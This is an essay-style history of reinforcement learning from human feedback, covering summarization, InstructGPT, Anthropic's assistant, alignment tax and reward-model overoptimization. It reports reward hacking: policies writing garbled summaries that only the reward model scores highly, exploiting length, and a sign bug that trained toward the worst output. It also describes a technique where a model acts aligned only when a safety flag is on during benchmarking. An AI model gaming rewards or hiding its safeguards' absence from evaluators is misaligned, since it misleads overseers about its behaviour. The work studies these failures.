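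The agreement rates also suggest that labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not. Two people choosing at random among four summaries would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, pairs of researchers agreed 61% of the time and pairs of labelers 46%, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time, though that last figure has a margin of error of 5 points. These numbers come from the paper's table. The paper's text has 46% for agreement between researchers and labelers, apparently taken from the wrong row.

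The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the benefit of online labeling on Reddit posts. Its introduction says labelers preferred the online model to one trained only on judgments of GPT-2's original outputs 71% of the time, but the results table gives 64% for Reddit and 65% for news. Both Reddit figures favor online labeling, but each policy came from a single training run, and the authors concede that the corresponding gap in ROUGE could be largely noise.

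On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices was preferred only 40% of the time over one trained on 30,000. The comparison used 1,024 posts, so chance in which posts were drawn explains only a few points of the gap. The rest must come from differences between training runs or from inconsistent labeling, unless the extra data did harm. The team had repeated its runs with other seeds when the labeler was simulated, but found this too expensive with people. It left error bars off its chart of win rates for the tasks with human labels because it had no estimate of the largest source of variation.

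### The flipped sign

During the project, someone reorganized the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so PPO trained the model to produce the continuations people would like least. This mistake alone would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect still kept the model's output close to natural language. Because the labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only that, regardless of the passage it was continuing.

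The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It would have passed a fluency check. The bug also showed that a reward model that learns what people want also learns what they most dislike, and that a single wrong sign is enough to train the policy to produce it. The labelers were best placed to notice but had no way to intervene. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

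### A parallel study from NLP

In the same year, NLP researchers in Darmstadt and at Bar-Ilan University trained summarizers on human ratings. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) first tested the metric, as translation researchers would have done. They used existing ratings for 500 news articles, each with a reference summary and four machine summaries. Paulus and colleagues had built two of the four summarization systems at Salesforce.

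ROUGE can rank whole systems well because its errors cancel out when scores are averaged over many articles. RL requires accurate scores for individual summaries, since each update depends on them. Böhm and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between ROUGE-1 and human ratings of single summaries. Of the summaries with good ROUGE-1 scores, people rated 39% as good.

Their learned reward used BERT to represent the article and the summary, and a small network to turn the two representations into a score. They tried training it to predict the ratings directly and to predict which of two summaries was rated higher. The second method, which uses the same formula as a reward model in RLHF, generally worked better. The learned reward needed no reference summary. The correlation with human ratings rose to about 0.51, but the share of summaries scored as good that people also rated as good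 rose only to 56%.

The best-controlled comparison changes only the summarizer's reward. With ROUGE as the reward, the system scored 40.9 on ROUGE-1 and received an average human rating of 1.75 out of 3. With the learned reward, ROUGE-1 fell to 39.2 and the rating rose to 2.20. Raters preferred the summary trained with the learned reward for 75% of the articles and the one trained with ROUGE for 15%. The comparison used only 20 articles and three raters, but the difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.0057).

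These raters were not the crowdworkers whose judgments had trained the reward, so this study avoided the circularity that worried Ziegler and colleagues. In other respects its evaluation was less demanding. Its best system could only extract sentences, so copying was part of its design and could not be discovered as a learned behavior. The researchers also gave that system a bonus of 0.5 for each of an article's first three sentences that it selected, and chose the size of the bonus by reading the output. Their human evaluation did not include lead-3, the baseline that had made OpenAI's model look weak.

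### The repairs of 2020

OpenAI tried again with larger models, using only the Reddit posts as training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed where training started, when they collected labels and how they treated labelers.

The 2020 experiments started RL from a model already trained on reference summaries. The 2019 results had suggested this approach, because the model trained on references before RL had copied only 6% of its sentences when summarizing Reddit posts and 30% when summarizing news. Supervised training on reference texts was standard NLP practice. Its drawback in 2019 was that the model paraphrased inaccurately, a problem that larger models and better labels could be expected to reduce.

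They also replaced online labeling with batches. Labelers judged a large batch of summaries, the researchers fitted a reward model to all the judgments so far, and PPO trained a policy against that fixed model. New summaries from the policy could go into the next batch. Ziegler and colleagues had proposed this, mainly because slower labeling leaves time to check quality and because a bug in one part no longer breaks everything else. The procedure is closer to ordinary supervised learning than to RL, and it brought back some of the danger of training against a fixed reward model, which Christiano and colleagues had found in Pong.

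OpenAI invested most heavily in its labelers. According to the company's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed the incentive to hurry. The researchers first spent a long time reading summaries themselves. They then trained the contractors, explained what they meant by a good summary, answered questions in a chat room and held individual video calls. Throughout the project, they monitored how often the contractors agreed with them.

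Labelers and researchers now agreed on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The labelers were choosing between two summaries instead of four, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019. A rough comparison is possible if both are rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On this scale, agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit posts rose from 0.17 to 0.54, while agreement among researchers hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. The task had apparently not become much clearer, but the labelers were now applying the researchers' standard.

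Labelers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model about ten times as large, trained only on reference summaries, 43% of the time. For the best model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was 70%. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries a perfect overall score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the references.

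Beating the reference summaries was a low bar because Reddit users had written them quickly for their own posts, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models had probably not reached human-level performance. OpenAI also had not tested whether spending the same money on excellent summaries for supervised training would have worked as well. The labelers who judged the models came from the same workforce that had trained them. The agreement checks reduced this risk but tied the result to the researchers' taste.

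When Stiennon and colleagues tried their models on news articles without further training, labelers rated each article's first three sentences (lead-3) above the models' much shorter summaries. They also preferred lead-3 to the human references, as the hurried labelers had in 2019. The researchers examined the 20 cases where labelers most strongly preferred lead-3 to the reference and thought that their reasons made sense. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The 2019 labelers may therefore have preferred copied text partly because the news references were flawed, though this doesn't explain the result on Reddit.

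### Summaries that only the reward model liked

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores stopped tracking summary quality. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the references. At first, the summaries improved as the reward model predicted. With more optimization, the predicted quality kept rising, but the labelers' ratings leveled off and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

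In one post, a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The heavily optimized policy at the far end of the curve wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continued in the same style, and ended with a rude demand to change some policy, "pls". Several of its summaries of unrelated posts ended with almost the same demand. No labeler had asked for such text, but the reward model had been trained on few examples of it, if any, and happened to score it highly.

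This seems to have been the first curve of its kind for text, and it combined practices from both fields. RL researchers already plotted learning curves and knew about reward hacking. But text has no equivalent of a game score, so Stiennon and colleagues had to pay people to judge summaries for each point on the curve, as NLP researchers did when they checked a metric. Later researchers fitted equations to similar curves.

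The curve also shows the limits of an argument by Böhm and colleagues that a good reward need not be a good evaluation metric. They reasoned that a metric must rank summaries of every kind and quality, while a reward mostly has to separate the best from the mediocre in a single task. This holds for the summaries a system writes early in training, but a strong optimizer soon produces kinds of text that were never in the data, and the reward then has to score that text low.

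### ROUGE loses its agreement with people

ROUGE became worse at predicting labelers' preferences as the models improved. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their supervised models, labelers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The reward model still matched labelers' preferences on 62% of those pairs.

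Such a drop is expected when both summaries are fluent and roughly correct, because they then differ in which point they emphasize or whether a detail is right. Neither difference has much to do with how many words each summary shares with the one the Reddit user wrote. The metric had become uninformative at the stage when developers most needed to tell good models apart.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) was not convinced that ROUGE was at fault. The reviewer pointed out that the models had both high ROUGE scores and high human ratings, so the two might be correlated. The reviewer also argued that if RL on ROUGE did equally well, there would be "no point in doing RL by human feedback". The first argument conflates two kinds of correlation that Böhm and colleagues had separated, because ROUGE can correctly identify which system is better on average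 and still be useless for choosing between two summaries of the same post.

The published paper contains a close substitute for the experiment needed to test the second argument. The researchers had a supervised model write many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest on a given measure. More candidates meant stronger optimization. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, quality as judged by labelers peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than when they used the reward model. This tested selection rather than RL, but it compared a fixed metric and a learned reward under the same procedure, which Paulus and colleagues had not been able to do.

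### Length

Longer summaries tend to cover more of the post, and the contractors tended to prefer them. The researchers had expected this problem and kept only posts whose reference summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that a model could not win simply by writing much more than the reference. The policy learned to write summaries of the maximum length. After a statistical correction for length, the largest model's win rate against the references fell from 70% to about 65%, so length accounted for about a quarter of its lead over 50%.

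The reward model learned the preference for longer summaries and showed it more strongly than people did. In one test, when people improved a summary by making it shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. The model was otherwise sensitive to meaning. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, it preferred the correct version 97% of the time.

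The length limit did not apply to the comparisons used to train the reward model. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) examined the released data and found summaries of up to 169 tokens, using a slightly different count that puts the longest reference summary at 53. The typical difference was small, with a median of 32 tokens for the summaries people chose and 30 for those they rejected. PPO can still push such a small tendency to the limit, as it did here. Programming habits can add to the problem. Many developers use the same token to end a text and to pad the training data, and a model trained to ignore that token may never learn to stop.

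OpenAI measured the effect of length and subtracted it, which was consistent with NLP research. BLEU already penalized short output, and others had recently shown that longer summaries could get higher ROUGE scores. Böhm and colleagues had controlled length more bluntly, by stopping their summarizer at 1.2 times the length of the reference. OpenAI applied its correction after training, so it made the reported win rate fairer but did not shorten the policy's summaries.

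### A repair from neither field

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers did not repeat their training runs with new seeds, which is the first fix RL researchers would have made. A single RL run of the largest model took about 320 GPU-days. Four years later, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the method with openly available models of three sizes and trained each with four seeds. Larger models again won more often against the reference summaries, and the two larger sizes outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. However, Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 as the judge, so they did not repeat the human evaluation.

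The work with labelers is harder to assign to a field. NLP researchers had written guidelines for annotators and measured agreement for decades, and in that sense OpenAI was doing the same work with more care and money. But paying by the hour and talking to people on video calls are ordinary good management, and they counted for little under either field's standards of proof. One NeurIPS reviewer wrote that a "high-touch relationship with labelers" could not count as a contribution. Others found little new in the method, wanted more comparisons with existing summarizers, or thought an NLP conference or journal would suit the paper better. The first reviewer later raised their score by four points, and NeurIPS accepted the paper for its strong results and its dataset despite "little technical novelty".

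The researchers themselves blamed label quality for the 2019 failure and focused on improving it in 2020. It is unclear how much of the improvement in results came from better labels, because they also changed the size of the models, the starting point and the timing of the labels. OpenAI's money made all of these changes possible. According to both papers, the reason for the changes was safety. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to teach models criteria such as "don't lie", and saw summarization as practice for tasks in which people and AI systems would have to discuss what a model had done.

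For summaries, the researchers could reasonably use their own judgment as the standard for labelers to match. OpenAI warned that this would not be appropriate for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, it wrote, groups affected by the technology should help define good behavior and be included among the labelers.

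## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, 2022

OpenAI's summarization team had trained its labelers to share the researchers' idea of a good summary. OpenAI then applied the same method to almost everything customers asked of GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model, including stories, emails, lists of ideas and advice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting family of models, called InstructGPT.

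About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 comparison pairs for relatively little work, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together. They then used PPO to train the policy against the reward model, with the usual KL penalty.

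### Win rate as the main result

OpenAI defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty and harmlessness were hard to measure. Honesty depends on what a model believes, which nobody can observe directly, so the researchers tested whether its statements were true. They also stopped asking labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, because labelers had to guess too much about how someone would use the output. Their main measure was labelers' preferences on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

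Labelers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. When the models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

Preference also replaced held-out loss, the usual NLP measure, in decisions during development. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the example answers, its held-out loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, normally a signal to stop. They trained for 16 passes because human ratings and reward-model scores were still improving. They also chose the final PPO models by human ratings.

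Labelers put helpfulness first when they ranked outputs for training, but in the final evaluation they were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and InstructGPT made up information about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text.

Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the labelers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging.

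### Did the NLP datasets or the customers' prompts set the wrong test?

NLP researchers taught models to follow instructions by fine-tuning them on FLAN and T0, large collections of existing NLP tasks rewritten as instructions in ordinary language. To compare this approach with InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

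Ouyang and colleagues concluded that public NLP datasets do not reflect how people use language models. Researchers had built these datasets around tasks that automatic metrics can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of prompts from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also thought that the datasets lacked the variety of real requests.

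The argument is persuasive within limits, but the comparison favored InstructGPT. Its training prompts and the test prompts both came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. Most came from people already using earlier versions of InstructGPT. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward their networks. OpenAI also left out prompts from finished products. The 57% therefore reflects what early customers tried on a web page in about 2021, which may differ from what the public would later want.

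The comparison is also weak evidence of how useful human preferences are as a training signal. The model that OpenAI had fine-tuned only on the contractors' example answers beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and the T0 model about 73% of the time. The paper's introduction understates this gap by describing the two as "slightly worse" than this baseline. Much of InstructGPT's advantage over FLAN and T0 must have come from training on the right kind of request. Preference training added to that advantage, since InstructGPT beat the same baseline 73% of the time.

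OpenAI checked for favoritism in two ways. It repeated the comparison with GPT-3 on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. It also hired a second set of labelers from the same vendors. These labelers had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did.

A further experiment split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The small drop is only limited evidence that the models generalize to new labelers, because all five groups had passed the same screening, which selected partly for agreement with the researchers. The second set of labelers is a better test and makes it unlikely that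 InstructGPT had learned only the particular preferences of 40 people. Still, contractors of any kind might all prefer answers that look good at a glance. None of them had written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

### The alignment tax

Researchers still used NLP benchmarks to check whether fine-tuning had damaged a model. After PPO training, the InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public datasets, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". The term generally means the extra cost of making an AI system aligned. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and says that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, popularized the term. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Christiano distinguishes between persuading developers to pay the tax and reducing it, which is what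 OpenAI tried to do.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four tests, with and without worked examples in the prompt. In SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage and is scored on the overlap between its answer and a reference answer. In HellaSwag, it chooses which of four endings best continues a short description. The translation score is BLEU.

| Test | GPT-3 | After PPO | After PPO-ptx |
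|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

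PPO-ptx was the remedy, and it is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. It adds a term to what training maximizes:

objective = penalized reward + γ × log-probability of ordinary text

The ordinary text comes from GPT-3's original training data. For every answer the policy wrote, training also used eight samples of this text and rewarded the policy for still predicting them well. The researchers set γ to 27.8, and the extra computation doubled the training time. Salesforce had used a similar mixture in 2017 to keep its summarizer's sentences readable.

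Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler fix, did not work. When the researchers raised the penalty to 100 times its usual size on the smallest model, the reward dropped sharply and the SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered. The scores probably stayed low because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts seldom require, whereas random pretraining text exercises many of them.

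PPO-ptx raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and recovered about three quarters of the loss in translation with examples in the prompt. On DROP without examples, it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost. The researchers had used SQuAD and DROP to test different values of γ, so the gains on HellaSwag and translation are probably more independent evidence.

Some of the tax may have come from style. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and a model writes "The second largest age group was 25 to 44", the answer is correct but earns only about half the points for overlap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, suggests testing whether careful prompting or a few examples restore a skill. If they do, training has only suppressed the skill, and the guide reserves the term "alignment tax" for that case. If even many examples fail, the model has forgotten it. By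 this test, the PPO model's loss on DROP looks partly like suppression, because examples cut the gap with GPT-3 from 14 points to 7. On SQuAD they cut it only from 21 to 18, which looks more like forgetting.

### Why OpenAI paid to protect benchmark scores

The decision to adopt PPO-ptx is in tension with the argument about FLAN and T0. The researchers had argued that public NLP datasets poorly reflect what customers want, yet they doubled the compute for a training stage to protect their scores on such datasets. Questions about a supplied text made up only 2.6% of customers' prompts. Labelers liked the models about equally with and without the extra term, so the win rate gave no reason to add it. The researchers probably added it because they still held NLP's expectation that a new model should not fall behind on standard tests.

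OpenAI also had a strategic reason to want a low alignment tax. If alignment makes a model worse at some tasks, people who care about those tasks will choose an unaligned model. Jan Leike, who co-led the project, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because a company whose product costs 10% more than its competitors' could lose many customers. This doesn't explain why OpenAI measured the tax with SQuAD and DROP.

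Leike thought standard benchmarks missed much of what mattered. Pretrained models are hard to use because they are not trained to help, so for most customers alignment training improved performance. He proposed measuring the alignment tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

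He also counted the cost of development and the delay before release as taxes. His rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and the work took about nine months. The final training run used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

### Anthropic's Elo scores

Anthropic, whose founders included several people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, published a similar project soon afterwards. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, and training then favored the other one.

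To compare models, crowdworkers talked to two at once and chose between their replies. The researchers converted the resulting win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If one model leads another by d points, the expected win rate is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 64%. A lead of 174 points corresponds to 73%, the same rate the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a reward gap of 1. Elo scores and reward-model scores therefore use the same model of preference on different scales, though Elo scores are fitted to entire systems and reward-model scores to single answers. Public leaderboards later used such ratings to rank chatbots.

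Anthropic reported separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which revealed a conflict that a single win rate would have hidden. Crowdworkers found the models trained only for helpfulness more helpful, but also far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Anthropic also retrained models roughly every week on fresh comparisons, and these scored higher than models trained on a fixed dataset. Because the retrained models also had more training data, the researchers repeated the comparison with datasets of equal size, and crowdworkers again preferred the model trained on newer data.

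An Elo score assumes that each competitor has one level of quality, whoever the opponent is. A comparison with professional writers violated this assumption. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model to the writers 56% of the time, an Elo lead of about 42 points. The model trained only for helpfulness led the writers by about 7 points, although crowdworkers had rated it the more helpful of the two models. The researchers suspected that the writers' prompts differed from crowdworkers' usual conversations, and they showed the writers' score as a wide band on their chart.

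Anthropic's researchers also questioned the near-parity with writers. Many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions", and when the researchers pressed a model harder, it produced text insisting that five is greater than seven. Crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that did not work. They agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had chosen them for the quality of their writing without filtering for agreement, hoping that variety would make up for inconsistency.

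### What a bonus on MMLU or HellaSwag means

Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven language benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy after RLHF. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models gained accuracy without examples in the prompt and stayed about the same with them. Anthropic called this an "alignment bonus". The company used no equivalent of PPO-ptx, and its KL penalty was so small that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

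Anthropic's researchers connected the difference to evidence that larger models forget less during fine-tuning. Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on HellaSwag after PPO. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI first fine-tuned on example answers, and a model with only that stage already scored 5 points below GPT-3 on HellaSwag when the prompt included examples. Anthropic also listed the possible answers in its multiple-choice prompts, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. It had also collected its comparisons with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited the larger models better.

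A higher score on MMLU or HellaSwag can show that RLHF has not erased the knowledge needed for those questions. It may also show that the model has become better at understanding the task. That would explain why scores rose when the prompt contained no examples but not when it did, since examples already make the task clear. Anthropic's programming results fit this explanation. RLHF raised the scores of large coding models, but giving the original model a suitable prompt worked slightly better.

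Such a bonus cannot show whether a model is honest or whether it refuses to help someone cause harm. InstructGPT outscored GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but in one of the paper's examples it answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with tips on avoiding detection. GPT-3, which was worse at following instructions, only listed other questions. OpenAI wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of its models was that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

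*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues more broadly that some alignment methods make models more capable. Its authors conceded in reply to a critic that it may be too simple to say a whole technique has a negative tax, because a slight change in how someone applies it could produce misaligned behavior. OpenAI's flipped sign in 2019 was one such change.

### Whose preferences, and how far they were met

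Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", not to human values in general. The group consisted mainly of the labelers, most of whom lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the researchers who wrote their instructions. Customers also influenced the result through their prompts, but they did not represent everyone the model might affect. Labelers disagreed on about 27% of comparisons, and usually only one person judged each comparison, so most of these disagreements did not appear in the training data.

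InstructGPT's results on safety measures were mixed. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, about the same amount without such a request, and much more when the prompt asked for offensive text. It was no less biased on two standard tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that an automatic grader judged both true and informative rose from 25% to 69%. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, pointed out that the grader overstated the gains. In their main text, the InstructGPT researchers instead reported human ratings, which showed a "small but significant" improvement.

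Anthropic summarized its findings under the heading "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits and Essentially No Cost to Performance". This overstates the evidence, since the values were those of crowdworkers who interpreted "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. Bai and colleagues were more cautious in the paper's discussion, where they acknowledged that they had studied average rather than worst-case behavior and feared that their models might be aligned only "on the surface". They also warned that human feedback no longer properly penalizes a model's errors once they become too subtle for people to notice.

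### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If people prefer more capable assistants, a rising preference score may reflect greater capability and nothing specific to safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this across 26 chat models. They took the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

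| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | A model judge's grades for conversations | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two chatbots | 62% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventures | −50% |
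| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Higher scores mean safer behavior, so the last row shows that more capable models were more sycophantic. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and recommend that the makers of any new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

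However, a correlation across models does not explain why a particular score rose. With InstructGPT, human preference did not follow capability, since raters preferred its smallest version to a far larger and more capable model. OpenAI also found that PPO raised the 175-billion-parameter model's win rate but lowered its scores on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can isolate the effect of a method, but they doubt that researchers will keep to such a rule once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias that includes unambiguous questions only as a reference point for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions have a 77% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

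The deeper disagreement is about what to conclude when a desirable trait improves with capability. Bai and colleagues were encouraged that large models could learn alignment along with other skills, because they saw behaving well as "just another capability". Ren and colleagues reply that such a trait will probably improve without special effort, so safety researchers should work on problems that remain or get worse as models grow. They add that greater capability makes misuse more dangerous. Their argument about where to spend research money is sound, but a truthful answer is no less valuable to the person who receives it.

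### Measuring the tax in 2026

Researchers still use benchmarks to measure how much capability a model loses in alignment training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to stop training when this loss, known as the alignment tax, passes an acceptable limit, typically a 2–5% drop on MMLU. It also lists a research-only technique in which a model behaves as aligned only when a safety flag is on, and developers turn the flag off for benchmarking. The resulting score would be for a model without the safeguards that users are supposed to get.

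*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the alignment tax as a case of a model losing old skills while it learns new ones. It proposes projecting the training updates, which usually means removing the part of each update that would interfere with earlier learning. PPO-ptx instead kept the earlier skills in use by continuing to train on the old data.

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the check for damage into a formula:

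capability loss = average benchmark score before alignment − average benchmark score after it

For the four tests in the InstructGPT table, with examples in the prompt, this average is a loss of 10.5 points for plain PPO and only 0.5 for PPO-ptx. The PPO-ptx average includes a gain of 2.9 points on HellaSwag and a loss of 3.2 in translation, which a customer who needed translations would have noticed.

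The same paper measures alignment by how often the model gives a higher probability to the answer people chose than to the one they rejected, using pairs held out from training. This applies held-out accuracy, which NLP researchers have long used, to preferences. The measure is easy to run and repeat, but both answers in each pair already exist, so it does not test whether people would like what the model writes itself.

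## Experiments on optimizing a reward model too far

In its 2020 summarization experiment, OpenAI paid people to judge the summaries for every point on the curve that showed quality falling under heavy optimization. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted enough points to fit equations, so they replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They could then grade a policy automatically using scores hidden from it during training, as researchers had done with game scores in 2017.

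The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. A policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation.

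Gao and colleagues gave cost as the reason for this design. Fitting a curve takes many measurements of small differences, and each would have needed many human labels. The RL practice of testing against a known score may also have influenced the design.

### Best-of-n and the two curves

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The developer samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This still changes the distribution of answers, and its KL divergence from the original policy depends only on n.

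To see why, rank all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n answers has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so high ranks become much more likely. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected answers. For the best of n, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

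For best-of-16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The formula assumes that no two answers tie.

Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

RL: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α represents the benefit of optimization and β how quickly over-optimization eats into it. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the peak is at d = 2, and the curve looks like this:

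| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

For RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, which are also invented values, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The RL equation can't be right near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope, but the alternatives the researchers tried fit the data worse.

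The researchers tested the best-of-n equation unusually well. They chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then collected data up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well. Their test of the RL equation was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest.

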